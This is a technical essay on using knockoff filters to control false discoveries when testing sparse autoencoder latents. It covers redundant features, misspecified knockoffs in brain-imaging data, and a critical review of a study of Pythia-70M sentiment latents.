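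| Estimated coefficients | 0% | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| Features | 44% | 96% | 68% | 36% |

The "ideal W's" use the true coefficients, so no real analysis could match them. BH is not proven to control FDR in either setting, although its actual FDR stayed at or below the target here.

The hard case is therefore one in which some weighted sum of many features hardly varies, not simply one in which the features resemble each other. The data then contain almost no information about the effect of that sum, so the coefficient estimates share a large error. The theorems cover only fixed-X knockoffs, but Gaussian model-X knockoffs face a similar limit. If a combination of features has almost no variance, the requirement on 2Σ − S forces the s of every feature with a sizeable weight in that combination towards zero.

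A researcher can check for this before she looks at the response. By Li and Fithian's rule of thumb, in the notation used here, an effect needs to be larger than about σ√(ln(1/q)/(ns)). With 300 inputs and a target of 10%, this is 0.09σ at s = 1, 0.28σ at s = 0.1 and 0.62σ at s = 0.02. If these thresholds are too high for the effects she expects, she can switch to other knockoffs or to BH. Either method keeps its guarantee because she chose it without using the response.

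The check would have been useful in their own example, which tested whether the previous day's market return predicted the returns of 470 stocks. At a target false discovery rate of 20%, BH selected 11 stocks, whereas knockoffs selected none in 26 of 30 runs. One could already tell from the values of s that only very strong effects had a good chance of being selected.

### Features that the others determine completely

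Redundancy is at its most extreme when the other features determine a feature exactly, so that Xⱼ = h(the others) for some function h. Its only valid knockoff is then the feature itself:

1. Exchangeability allows us to swap feature j alone. X̃ⱼ therefore has the same joint distribution with the other real features as Xⱼ has.
2. Xⱼ always equals h(the others), so X̃ⱼ must always equal h(the others) too. Hence X̃ⱼ = Xⱼ.
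3. Swapping two identical columns changes nothing, but antisymmetry requires the swap to reverse the sign of Wⱼ. So Wⱼ = 0, and knockoff+ never selects the feature.

When the other features determine Xⱼ exactly, the conditional null hypothesis for Xⱼ is true, because Xⱼ is constant given those features and a constant is independent of any response. This holds even if the network's output is a copy of Xⱼ, since Xⱼ still adds no information to the other features. Treating Xⱼ as null is therefore not a defect of knockoffs, and every valid conditional test would do the same.

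Some features in neural networks are exactly redundant. Many language models normalise a layer's activations by subtracting their mean. Before any learned rescaling, the normalised activations sum to zero, so each neuron's activation equals minus the sum of the others. Every neuron is therefore null in a conditional test that includes all of them, regardless of how the model uses them.

#### Why sparsity helps

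An SAE computes each latent by taking a weighted sum of the layer's activations, adding a constant, and applying an activation function that sets most of the results to zero. In the GPT-2 audit, 768 activations produced 24,576 latents. Any 768 of the sums before the activation function would generally be enough to determine the activations, and therefore all the other sums. If a researcher screened these sums, all of them would be conditionally null.

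The activation function discards most of that information. If 32 latents are active on a token, their values give 32 equations in 768 unknowns. From each inactive latent, we learn only that its sum was below some threshold. So the other latents usually narrow down a latent's value without determining it exactly.

How much a latent can still vary once the others are known depends on the SAE's activation function. Some SAEs keep exactly k latents active on every token, so a latent must be active if k − 1 others are and inactive if k others are. A valid knockoff for single tokens would therefore have to be active on exactly the same tokens as the original and could differ only in strength. If the model's output depended only on whether the latent was active, the latent would be conditionally null. The audit averaged over the tokens of each prompt, which hides the exact count.

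JumpReLU SAEs, which pass a value on only if it exceeds a learned threshold, do not fix the number of active latents. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the latents in these SAEs as nearly on or off. Two such latents that respond to the same word would activate at similar strengths, so they would be almost exact copies.

A small sample can also make features look redundant when they are not. With 300 prompts, the columns of 24,576 latents satisfy many exact linear equations by accident. Using their sample covariance in the Gaussian formula would generally force every s to zero. Recording activations on much more text removes the accidental equations but leaves the real ones.

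### Splitting, absorption and near-copies

Training also creates redundancy among the remaining latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, distinguishes two patterns. In splitting, a wider SAE replaces one latent with several more selective ones. In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs where it should, typically because a more specific latent activates instead. The review cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across a range of SAEs, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

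Splitting and absorption affect a conditional test differently from duplication. Suppose a latent for punctuation splits into one for commas, one for full stops and so on. These latents are active on different tokens, so each adds information that the others lack, and all of them may be non-null. But if there are k equally common latents, each is active on only 1/k of the relevant inputs, so the researcher needs roughly k times as much data to detect it. Absorption has a similar effect because the general latent becomes a poorer measure of the concept and part of the evidence moves to rare latents.

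Several latents may also carry the same information. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which latents often had very similar directions, or directions close to a mixture of a few more basic ones. This is limited evidence of redundancy, because Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that latents can have similar directions without similar activations, and the reverse. Two latents can have the same direction and never be active at the same time, or have perpendicular directions and identical activations. A conditional test uses only the activations, so only the second pair would be redundant.

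The audit gives more direct evidence for one response, failure. Its ten strongest latents together predicted failure no better than the strongest one alone, so a conditional test would probably have trouble selecting any of them.

### Testing groups of features

If the data can't separate ten latents, a researcher can ask whether the ten together add any information about the response. The null hypothesis for a group is that the response is independent of all the features in the group, given every feature outside it. Dai and Barber developed knockoffs for such hypotheses in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (2016). The FDR is then the expected share of selected groups that are null.

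Group knockoffs only have to remain exchangeable when whole groups are swapped, so they can differ much more from the originals. In the earlier example, two features had a correlation of 0.9, and their separate knockoffs had to stay close to the originals. If those two features are independent of all the others, their group knockoffs can be a freshly drawn pair that is uncorrelated with the originals. If two features are instead exact copies, each is conditionally null alone, but the group is non-null whenever their shared value matters.

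*A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs* (2024) gives two reasons why grouping increases power. The knockoffs differ more from the originals, and the fitted model no longer has to attribute an effect to one of several correlated features. The choice of knockoffs still matters after grouping. When Spector and Janson clustered correlated features, their criteria gave more power than minimising correlations.

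Testing groups of latents gives less specific results than testing individual ones. Selecting a group of 50 latents means that at least one of them adds information, without identifying which. At a 10% target, up to a tenth of the selected groups may be null on average, and no guarantee covers the share of null latents within the other groups. Each group also has to contain all the latents that are redundant with one another. If latents outside a group determine everything in it, the group is conditionally null, just as a single feature determined by others would be. In a large SAE, a group that avoids this could be too broad to interpret.

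Knockoff+ can also lose power because, at a target of 10%, it selects either at least ten groups or none. If the audit's 146 significant latents all reflected the word "keys" and formed one group, there would be only one real group to find, and knockoff+ would usually select nothing. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) partly solves this with a procedure that never has less power than the knockoff method it starts from. The procedure helps most when there are few discoveries or when the fixed design prevents good knockoffs, but it still can't find a feature that is conditionally null.

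### Removing duplicates before the test

A simpler approach is pruning, where the researcher keeps one latent from each set of near-copies and tests only those. If she chooses them without using the response, the FDR guarantee still holds, but the hypothesis changes. Selecting a latent now means "this latent or one of its copies", and the copy the model uses may be one she removed.

She also needs a reliable way to find redundancy, and comparing latents in pairs isn't enough. Suppose a general latent is exactly the sum of four specific ones that are never active together. Any four of the five determine the fifth, so all five are conditionally null. Suvorikova and colleagues measure the similarity of activations on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula for a split latent, if each specific latent accounts for a quarter of the general one's mean squared activation, its similarity to the general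 one is √(1/4) = 0.5. Removing only pairs with a similarity above 0.9 would leave all five. Predicting each latent from all the others would reveal the redundancy. Training for sparsity discourages this exact arrangement, because two latents are active where one would do, but approximate versions are plausible.

Another option is to train a less redundant SAE. *C²R* (2026) proposes a penalty for spreading one feature over several latents. The results would then describe the new SAE's latents, which may not correspond to the old one's. This may matter little if there was no particular reason to prefer the old SAE, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating any SAE as the unique set of a network's features.

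### Testing a different null hypothesis

A marginal test can select all ten latents for "keys" individually, but it can't show that they amount to one finding.

In an interventional test, the researcher ablates or replaces a feature and checks whether the model's output changes. Redundancy then no longer makes the null hypothesis true by definition. If the model uses latent A but not its exact copy B, only changing A affects the output, although no analysis of recorded activations could tell the two apart.

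But redundancy can hide effects here too. If a later layer reacts whenever A or B is active, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, and only removing both reveals that they matter. Testing pairs or larger groups would catch this but lose resolution, as group knockoffs do. Each test also requires new runs of the model, and the result depends on the value that replaces the feature.

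## When knockoffs do not match the data: brain images and sparse activations

Low power reduces the number of true discoveries but leaves the FDR guarantee intact. A wrong model of the features' joint distribution can invalidate the guarantee, because it breaks the exchangeability between null features and their knockoffs. Null features can then score higher than their knockoffs more often than they score lower, so the procedure selects too many of them.

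Knockoff+ relies on null features scoring higher than their knockoffs half the time. If they do so 60% of the time instead, there are 1.5 null features above the threshold for every one below its negative, and a list with a target false discovery rate of 10% can contain about 15% false discoveries. If they do so 75% of the time, the ratio is three to one and the share can reach about 30%. The researcher can't detect this excess from the output, because they don't know which features are null.

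### Brain images

Blain and colleagues studied how knockoffs can fail to match functional MRI data, where neighbouring parts of the brain have similar signals. Gaussian knockoffs can go wrong if the features are not Gaussian or if the estimate of their covariance matrix is poor.

To isolate the second problem, they simulated Gaussian data. They placed 500 features on a three-dimensional grid, drew 500 observations, and smoothed the values so that neighbouring features were correlated. Fifty of these features determined the response. They estimated the covariance with the graphical lasso, a standard method that assumes most pairs of features are unrelated once the others are known.

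The W's of the null features were almost perfectly symmetric around zero when the knockoffs were built from the true covariance matrix, but leaned towards positive values when the knockoffs were built from the estimated matrix. The FDR stayed below its target for light smoothing, up to a level that gives local correlations similar to those in real fMRI data. With heavier smoothing, it rose well above the target and kept rising as the correlations grew.

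They then used real images from the Human Connectome Project, which covered seven tasks, such as gambling. Each task had 1,556 observations and 1,000 features, each the average signal in one brain region. To know which features were null, they simulated the response. They fitted a lasso to the data from one task, applied its coefficients to the images from another task, and added noise, so any region with a coefficient of zero was null. Seven tasks give 42 ordered pairs, so they could repeat the experiment 42 times.

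Blain and colleagues tried five knockoff-based procedures with Gaussian knockoffs, and all five produced too many false discoveries. They plot the false discovery proportions but do not state them, so the excess is hard to put into a single number. Real brain signals need not be Gaussian and the covariance was again an estimate, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

The simulations of Blain and colleagues show that a poor covariance estimate can break false discovery rate control. After their test with a simulated disease, Candès and colleagues had conjectured that it would generally reduce power instead. The results probably differ because correlations were much weaker among the clustered SNPs in the earlier test.

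### Telling knockoffs from real data

Exchangeability allows all features to change places with their knockoffs at once. A table of valid knockoffs must therefore have the same distribution as the table of real features, and this is something a researcher can test without any response:

1. Label every real row 0 and every knockoff row 1, and mix them.
2. Train a classifier on part of the rows to predict the label.
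3. Measure its accuracy on the remaining rows.

If the two distributions are the same, the accuracy should be close to 50%. On the brain images, it was 95% for the Gaussian knockoffs.

Blain and colleagues ran the same test on two neural network generators, using their simulated data. One was a variational autoencoder, and the other was "deep knockoffs", a network trained to match the covariances and other aspects of the features' distribution. With as many observations as features, the classifier did clearly better than chance on both generators above about 100 features. With 500 features, neither generator passed at any sample size up to 2,000. Blain and colleagues dropped both before moving to the brain images, so their fMRI results cover only Gaussian knockoffs and their own alternative.

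The classifier's accuracy depends on the number of rows as well as on the quality of the knockoffs. In these simulations, accuracy rose with the sample size, even though a generator with more data should produce better knockoffs. Blain and colleagues suggest that the classifier also had more data to learn from and so could detect smaller differences. An accuracy of 52% on a few hundred rows is therefore weak evidence that the knockoffs are good.

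A good result can also be misleading because the test does not check which knockoff row belongs to which real row. Copies made by shuffling the rows of the feature table therefore pass, although they do not control the FDR. When Blain and colleagues shuffled half of the pairings between valid knockoffs and real rows, the FDR rose above its 5% target, but the classifier's accuracy could not change.

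They therefore add a second check, which uses an algorithm to find the pairing of real and knockoff rows that makes the pairs most similar overall. If this pairing differs from the actual one, the knockoffs can't be exchangeable. Their Gaussian knockoffs of brain images passed this check despite failing the first, so a researcher needs both. Passing both still doesn't prove exchangeability, which must hold for every possible swap. A stricter check would put features and knockoffs side by side and train the classifier to distinguish the original table from one in which a random half of the features are swapped with their knockoffs.

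### Predicting each feature from the others

Blain and colleagues propose a way to build knockoffs without estimating a covariance matrix. They train a lasso to predict each feature from the other features and the knockoffs already made. The knockoff's value in each row is the prediction for that row plus the prediction error from another, randomly chosen row. The knockoff therefore keeps what the feature shares with the others and replaces what is specific to it.

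This follows the general recipe of drawing each knockoff from the feature's distribution given everything else. If the features are Gaussian, the size of the prediction error doesn't depend on the values of the other features, so errors from different rows are interchangeable. Blain and colleagues prove that the draws approach the right distribution as the sample grows, if the features are Gaussian and the predictions become accurate.

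The recipe is slow because each step needs the knockoffs from earlier steps. A faster version predicts each feature only from the other real features, so all the models can be trained in parallel, but it is not exactly valid. If two features have correlation ρ and the errors are borrowed from independent rows, their knockoffs have correlation ρ³ instead of ρ. For ρ = 0.5 the result is 0.125, which is far off, but for ρ = 0.99 it is 0.97. The approximation is therefore better when features are strongly correlated, which is also when the Gaussian method fails.

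On the brain images, the new knockoffs brought false discoveries back to the expected level for all five procedures, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 51%. The parallel version was also about three times as fast as the Gaussian method on one processor, and 10 to 15 times as fast on 40 processors with up to 2,000 features. Most of the Gaussian method's running time goes to estimating the covariance matrix. With 1,000 features, the sequential version took nearly ten times as long as the parallel one. The GPT-2 audit would require 24,576 lasso models with 24,575 inputs each, a much larger problem than any in these benchmarks.

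### How far a wrong model can raise the FDR

A researcher never has a perfect model of her features, but Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019) proved in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that small errors in the model have small consequences. They measured these errors by a divergence computed separately for each feature.

Let P be the true distribution of feature j given all the other features, and Q the distribution that the researcher used to make the knockoffs. In row i, the feature has the value xᵢ and its knockoff the value x̃ᵢ. The divergence is

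Dⱼ = Σᵢ log [ (P(xᵢ) / P(x̃ᵢ)) / (Q(xᵢ) / Q(x̃ᵢ)) ]

The first ratio is the true odds of the real value against the knockoff value, and the second is the odds under the researcher's model. If the model is right, the ratios are equal and Dⱼ is zero. The larger Dⱼ is, the easier it is to tell from the data which of the two columns is real.

For any ε, consider only the null features with a divergence of at most ε. Barber and colleagues show that, on average, they make up at most q × e^ε of the features that knockoff+ selects. The reason is that such a feature's W can be positive at most e^ε times as often as it is negative, which is the ratio in the calculation at the start of this section. With a target of 10%:

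- For ε = 0.1, a null feature beats its knockoff at most about 52.5% of the time, and the bound is 11.1%.
- For ε = 1, it can win up to 73% of the time, and the bound is 27.2%.

Above ε = 2.3, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. To bound the whole FDR, the researcher must add the probability that some null feature has a divergence above ε. The theorem also requires her to estimate Q from separate data, which is easy in interpretability because she can record activations on other text.

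#### Why more data makes it harder

Dⱼ is a sum over rows. Each row adds a small amount on average if the model is slightly wrong, so the total grows with the sample. Barber and colleagues work this out for a model whose odds between any two values of a feature are never off by more than a factor of e^δ. With n rows and p features, all divergences are then below nδ²/2 + 2δ√(n ln p) with a probability of at least 1 − 1/p. The table applies this to 24,576 features and a target of 10%:

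| Rows | Bound on the FDR if the odds are off by up to 0.1% | Bound if they are off by up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11% | 31% |
| 3,000 | 14% | above 100% |
| 50,000 | 43% | above 100% |

A researcher who collects more prompts to gain power therefore also needs a better model of her features. For Gaussian features, Barber and colleagues give the rough rule that the number of unlabeled samples should be much more than n × s × (ln p)², where s is the number of features that each feature depends on directly. With 300 prompts in the test and s = 10, that means well over 300,000 unlabeled prompts. That is feasible for GPT-2 small, but the rule also assumes that the method can find the right sparse pattern of dependence.

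These worst-case bounds hold for every possible importance measure, including one designed to exploit flaws in the knockoffs. The real FDR may be much lower with a lasso, which looks for features that predict the response and uses only a coarse summary of the data. Barber and colleagues also prove that no general bound could be much tighter. If a feature's divergence is almost always at least ε, then for some response there is a selection method that would be valid if the researcher's model were correct, but whose FDR is at least about q × (2 − e^−ε). With a target of 10%, this lower bound is 10.95% for ε = 0.1, just below the upper bound, and 16.3% for ε = 1.

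Researchers can't compute Dⱼ from recorded activations because it depends on the true distribution P, which they don't know. If they knew P, they would use it to make the knockoffs, and Dⱼ would be zero. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for understanding what kind of error matters, and researchers need other checks to tell whether a given set of knockoffs is good enough.

### Why sparse activations are a hard case

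The distribution of an SAE latent is very unlike a Gaussian. A latent is exactly zero on most inputs, is never negative in the usual designs, and can be far above its average when active.

Latent 17,491 from the GPT-2 audit, for example, was zero on 255 of the 300 prompts and averaged about 15 on the other 45. Over all prompts, its mean was about 2.2 and its standard deviation about 5.3. A Gaussian copy with the same mean and standard deviation would be negative on about a third of the prompts and exactly zero on none. The rule "a row is real if this latent is exactly zero" would classify 85% of the real rows and all the knockoff rows correctly, an accuracy of 92.5% from one latent. A rule that used several latents would be almost perfect. The word "keys" is much rarer in ordinary text than in these prompts, so in ordinary text the latent would be zero even more often and its active values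 would lie further from the mean.

The bound from the previous part gives no protection here, because Barber and colleagues assume that the true distribution and the model allow the same set of values. Under a Gaussian model, an exact zero has probability zero, so a single row can be enough to tell the real column from its knockoff.

Whether a classifier can tell such knockoffs from the real activations depends on the type of classifier. A logistic regression on the raw values would do no better than chance, because it detects only differences in means, and the Gaussian copy has the right mean. A decision tree would easily separate the two by using the zeros in the real activations.

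#### A null latent that beats its copy

Knockoffs that do not resemble the data do not always raise the FDR. For example, Gaussian knockoffs of SNPs did not raise it in a test with a simulated disease. But a small constructed example shows how sparse latents can cause problems.

Suppose latent A is active on 1% of inputs, with a strength of 5 or 15 equally often. Latent B is active on a random half of those inputs, always with a strength of 10. The response is 1 when A is active and 0 otherwise. A alone determines the response, so B is conditionally null.

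The best linear prediction of the response nevertheless uses both latents, with a weight of 0.067 for A and 0.033 for B, because A's strength varies for reasons unrelated to the response and B helps correct for this. Adding Gaussian knockoffs with exactly the right means and covariances doesn't change these weights. Each knockoff is a weighted sum of A and B plus independent noise, so it adds nothing to a linear prediction that already includes A and B, and its weight is zero. With enough data and a light penalty, the lasso will therefore almost always give B a positive W.

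A valid knockoff of B would have had the same weight as B, because B is null and the two are exchangeable. If A and B had been Gaussian, B's weight would have been zero for any response that depended only on A. The error comes from the mismatch in distribution, and more data makes the error more certain. An SAE in which many latents are partly active on the same words could contain many null latents like B.

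### Other ways to make the comparison

Predicting each feature from the others would only partly solve this problem. Borrowed prediction errors preserve some of the large values, but the copy of a usually inactive latent would often be a small nonzero number, and sometimes a negative one. A lasso also predicts a weighted sum, which poorly describes when a latent switches on. A more suitable model would first draw whether the latent is active, given the others, and then draw its strength if it is.

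**Conditional knockoffs** remove the need to estimate parameters. Huang and Janson (2019), in *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning*, assume that the researcher knows the family of the features' distribution, such as Gaussian, but not its parameters. They condition on a sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that contains all the information about the parameters. For a Gaussian family, the summary consists of the sample means and covariances. Given this summary, the distribution of the data no longer depends on the unknown parameters, so the researcher can make exactly valid knockoffs. A permutation test uses the same idea when it keeps a variable's observed values and shuffles only their order.

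In simulations, Huang and Janson's method often lost almost no power compared with knowing the distribution exactly. It allows a model with on the order of as many parameters as the number of rows times the number of features, and unlabeled rows count too. An unrestricted Gaussian model of 24,576 latents has about 302 million parameters, so it would need at least some tens of thousands of rows. The method would address the estimation problem that Blain and colleagues found in their Gaussian simulations. It does not help when the assumed family of distributions is wrong, as a Gaussian family is for SAE latents.

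**Neural network generators** do not assume a particular family of distributions. Some are trained against a second network that tries to detect when features have been swapped with their knockoffs. Others, such as the one in *DiffKnock*, use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. In principle, these generators can learn exact zeros and long tails, but the validity of their knockoffs depends on how well the training went. Huang and Janson describe the early ones as promising in experiments, especially with few features, but without theoretical guarantees.

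The experimental evidence is mixed. According to Barber and colleagues, the original work on deep knockoffs found that they controlled the FDR well in practice, even on heavy-tailed features for which matching means and covariances was not enough. Blain and colleagues observed failures with at most 2,000 observations, which is very little for training a neural network. Interpretability researchers can record millions of activations, so they may do better, although they also have far more features.

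**Semi-knockoffs** avoid having to imitate the features at all. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, start from a model that already predicts the response. To test a feature, they make two artificial versions of it:

1. They predict the feature from all the other features, and add the prediction error from a randomly chosen row.
2. They predict it from all the other features and the response, and add the corresponding error from another random row.

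They then replace the real feature with each version in turn and compare the model's prediction errors. If the feature is null, the response doesn't help to predict it, so both versions come from the same distribution and are equally likely to give the smaller error. If the feature matters, the second version should usually be closer to the original and increase the error less. The differences in error replace the W's in the knockoff+ rule.

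Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that neither version is a valid knockoff. Both may contain negative values or lack exact zeros. This does not invalidate the comparison, because under the null both versions are unrealistic in the same way. This is a considerable advantage for sparse latents over methods that compare a real column with an artificial one.

However, the proof of FDR control assumes that the researcher knows the two predictions exactly. In practice she has to estimate them. For that case, Reyero Lobo and colleagues rely on large-sample results and on a conjecture that good estimates of the response and of the features can compensate for each other's errors. In the audit, she would need two models per latent, or 49,152 in total. The method can also miss a feature if the response affects its spread but not its average, because the two predictions are then the same. Because the method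 tests the conditional null, it has the same difficulty with near-duplicate latents as ordinary knockoffs.

### Testing the whole procedure with a simulated response

None of these methods comes with a guarantee that covers real SAE latents. A researcher can still measure how often her procedure goes wrong, as Candès and colleagues did with genotypes and Blain and colleagues with brain images. She keeps the real activations and replaces only the response:

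1. Choose a small set of latents, such as 50, and compute a response from these latents plus noise.
2. Make the knockoffs and run the selection exactly as in the planned study.
3. Compute the false discovery proportion, counting every selected latent outside the chosen set as false.
4. Repeat with new sets and new noise, and compare the average with the target.

Every latent outside the chosen set is conditionally null by construction. If the false discovery proportion varies by about ten percentage points between repetitions, 100 repetitions are enough to estimate its average to within about one point.

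The choice of simulated response can determine whether a simulation reveals a flaw in the knockoffs. In the example with latents A and B, a simulated response equal to A's strength plus noise would have given B a weight of zero, and the flaw in the Gaussian copies would probably have gone unnoticed. The flaw appears only when the response depends on whether A is active. A researcher should therefore simulate responses with thresholds and interactions as well as weighted sums, especially if the real response is a neural network's output.

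The simulated effects should also be strong enough to find. If they are so weak that knockoff+ selects nothing, the false discovery proportion is zero and even bad knockoffs pass. The simulation should also have as many rows as the real study, because errors in the knockoffs become more visible in larger samples.

It is also better not to choose the latents completely at random, because real effects may be concentrated among latents that are active on the same words, where false discoveries are most likely. Blain and colleagues instead took the coefficients from a different task. For a language model, a researcher could fit a lasso to one behaviour, such as failure on a set of prompts, and use the selected latents to simulate a response on other text.

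## Knockoffs applied to sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M

In November 2025, Enkhbayar published a study that used model-X knockoffs to find which SAE latents of a small language model carry information about the sentiment of film reviews. As Enkhbayar claims, this may well be the first application of model-X knockoffs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. But Xu and colleagues had already used knockoffs to select image concepts in 2023, which contradicts Enkhbayar's broader claim that the study is the first application to interpretability of any kind.

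### From 32,768 latents to 129

The model was Pythia-70M, one of the smallest in the Pythia family. It has six layers and 512 activations per token in each, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The study had five steps:

1. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from SST-2 through the model and passed the activations of layer 3 through an SAE with 32,768 latents. SST-2 is a collection of text from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.
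2. Only the 512 latents with the most activity on these sentences went into the test.
3. Enkhbayar estimated the covariance matrix of the 512 latents, added a ridge term (a constant on the diagonal that makes the matrix easier to invert), and drew Gaussian knockoffs.
4. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the kind of penalty the lasso uses, predicted the label from the 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs. Its coefficients gave the W's.
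5. Knockoff+ selected latents at a target FDR of 10%.

The threshold on W came out at 0.158, and 129 latents passed.

The paper gives the SAE's expansion factor, the number of latents per activation dimension, as 8. That can't be right, because 8 × 512 is only 4,096 and the study's SAE has 32,768 latents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a public set of SAEs for this model with that number of latents per layer, and gives it as 64 × 512. The error doesn't affect the calculations, but it could mislead a reader about how much of the SAE the study covered. The 512 latents studied are 1.6% of the total, but would be 12.5% if the expansion factor were 8.

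### What 129 selections imply

The paper's numbers imply that at most 11 latents lost clearly to their knockoffs (W ≤ −0.158), because Knockoff+ requires (1 + N)/129 ≤ 0.1, where N is the number of such latents.

The number of latents with W at or below −0.158, N, is almost certainly 11. Knockoff+ uses the smallest threshold at which the estimated share of false selections is at most 10%, so the estimate must exceed 10% at the next smaller absolute value of W. A positive W there would have lowered the estimate, so that W must be negative. Counting it raises the estimate from 12/129 = 9.3% to 13/129 = 10.1% if N is 11, but only to 9.3% if N is 10. N could be smaller only if no latent had a nonzero W below 0.158 in absolute value, which is unlikely with 512 latents.

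The 512 latents therefore divide as follows:

| W | Latents |
|---|---|
| 0.158 or more (selected) | 129 |
| Between −0.158 and 0.158 | 372 |
| −0.158 or less | 11 |

The split of 129 to 11 in favour of the originals is strong evidence against pure chance. If all 140 latents in the top and bottom rows were null and the knockoffs were valid, each would have been equally likely to land in either row, and the probability of a split at least this favourable to the originals would be less than one in 10²⁴. Accounting for how knockoff+ chooses the threshold would not make the result much less extreme.

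The paper's conclusion calls the result 129 "real features", which is too strong even if the knockoffs are valid. A 10% target allows about 13 false selections in a list of this length, and the number in one run could be higher. In the worst case in the proof for knockoff+, false selections behave like the heads in a series of fair coin flips that stops at the twelfth tail. Their number then averages 12 with a standard deviation of about 5, so a list with 17 false latents, or 13%, would not be unusual.

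#### Negative values are not a warning about a latent

A null latent's W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so some negative W's are expected by chance. Many of the 11 negative W's could change sign with newly drawn knockoffs. Enkhbayar interprets them as a sign of misleading features, but there is no reason to single these latents out as harmful.

The sign of W is also unrelated to whether a latent is associated with positive or negative sentiment. A latent for the word "awful" might have a large negative coefficient in the regression, but its W would still be positive if its knockoff's coefficient were smaller in absolute value.

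#### The 5.40 ratio

The abstract reports a "5.40x separation" between the knockoff statistics of selected and unselected latents. Knockoff+ selects the latents with the largest W's, so some separation is guaranteed. Its size is also weak evidence of signal, because random numbers can produce ratios this large. Among 512 random draws from an exponential distribution, the largest quarter would average about 4.4 times as much as the rest. If half of the numbers were zero, as is common for lasso coefficients, the ratio would be above 16.

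The ratio would be informative if one half of the sentences were used to choose the two groups and the other half to compute the W's. Null latents that passed by luck would then tend to have W's closer to zero.

### What the 383 unselected latents may contain

According to the abstract, about 25% of the latents carry task-relevant information and 75% do not. The 25% is the share that knockoff+ selected. Calling the other 75% irrelevant assumes that every unselected latent is null. FDR control doesn't justify this assumption, because it limits false selections but not missed features.

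If 12 of the 129 selections are false, 117 are true. How many non-null latents there are in total then depends on the power of the procedure, which is unknown:

| Power | Non-null latents among the 512 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 130 | 25% |
| 50% | 234 | 46% |
| 25% | 468 | 91% |

The claim that 75% of features carry no signal is therefore roughly right only if power was about 90% or higher. Power that high would be surprising for Gaussian knockoffs of correlated features.

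The W's of the 372 latents in the middle could narrow this down. If all of these latents were null, their nonzero W's would be split about equally between positive and negative. A clear excess of positive values would suggest that many relevant latents were too weak to pass. Enkhbayar has released the code, which according to the paper saves the knockoff statistics, so this would be easy to check.

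The test is conditional, so a latent is null if it adds no information about sentiment beyond what the other 511 latents provide. A truly null latent may therefore still predict sentiment well on its own.

The same confusion affects the paper's warning that naive analyses of features "will be dominated by false positives". Enkhbayar did not run such an analysis. With 4,096 sentences, the standard error of a correlation near zero is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. If BH at 10% selected 129 of the 512 latents, its p-value cut-off would be about 0.025, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.035 with the label. Even Bonferroni at 10% would require a correlation of only about 0.06. Marginal tests might well select most of the 512 latents, and nearly all of those selections could be correct rejections of the marginal null.

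### What the cut to 512 changes

The study could not have used the whole dictionary in this form, because the sample covariance matrix is singular with 32,768 latents and 4,096 sentences. Enkhbayar says the latents were cut because the method needs more sentences than latents. The selection used only the latents' activity, not the labels, so it doesn't bias the test. But it changes the null hypothesis, which is now that a latent adds nothing to the other 511 latents in the table, rather than to the other 32,767 in the SAE.

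This makes non-null latents more common, because a latent can be a proxy for others missing from the table. For example, if the latents for "terrible" and "dull" are too rare for the top 512, a more general latent that is active on many words of criticism may be a true discovery in their place. Each of the 129 selections could be a proxy for one or more of the 32,256 latents that Enkhbayar did not test.

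Enkhbayar acknowledges that the cut may miss rare but important features. How rare a feature can be and still pass depends on how activity is measured. Enkhbayar calls the selection "energy-based", and energy usually means the average squared activation. By that measure, a latent active on 1% of the sentences would have to be ten times as strong when active to score as high as one active on all of them with constant strength.

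For sentiment, the rare latents may be among the most informative. Suppose half of the 4,096 sentences are negative and a latent is active on only 20, all negative. The probability of this by chance is about one in a million, which is low enough to pass a one-sided Bonferroni test at 5% for the entire dictionary, but the latent would probably have too little energy to be among the 512.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a similar problem in SAEs trained on two larger Pythia models. Ranking latents by how often they were active favoured those that are always on, and every latent that then came out as "most interpretable" had "the" as its top token. Choosing the "most selective" latents instead at first gave top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, too few for an experiment. These SAEs were of a different type and the ranking used frequency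 instead of energy, so the result shows only what could have happened in the sentiment study. Latents that are active nearly everywhere can also have real functions, such as tracking parts of speech.

A better compromise might be to keep only latents that are active on some minimum number of sentences, then drop near-duplicates. Both steps can be done without the labels. This would probably still leave more than 512 latents, but the study used only 4,096 labelled examples and could have used more, since SST-2's standard training set has about 67,000.

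### A Gaussian model of latents that are not Gaussian

According to the abstract, the FDR guarantee holds under the standard model-X assumptions, with a Gaussian "surrogate" for the distribution of the latents, but according to the list of contributions, the method needs no distributional assumption. The two statements are compatible only if the second is about the relation between the latents and the label, which knockoffs make no assumption about. The method only requires the distribution of the latents to be correct, and a Gaussian is wrong for values that are never negative and often zero. The conclusion's "provable FDR ≤ 0.1" therefore doesn't apply to the 129 latents.

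The paper also describes knockoffs as "guaranteed to have no true association with the response". That description fits shuffled copies, which do not control the FDR. Valid knockoffs are usually associated with the response because they are correlated with the features that matter.

#### How the choice of latents and tokens affects the fit

Keeping only the most active latents probably reduced the error of the Gaussian model. The error also depends heavily on how token activations are combined into one number per sentence. Suppose a latent is active on 10% of tokens, independently, and a sentence has 20 tokens. If only the last token is used, the latent is zero on 90% of sentences, whereas the average over all tokens is zero on only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and its distribution is closer to a Gaussian. Two studies of the same model and SAE could therefore have knockoffs of very different quality.

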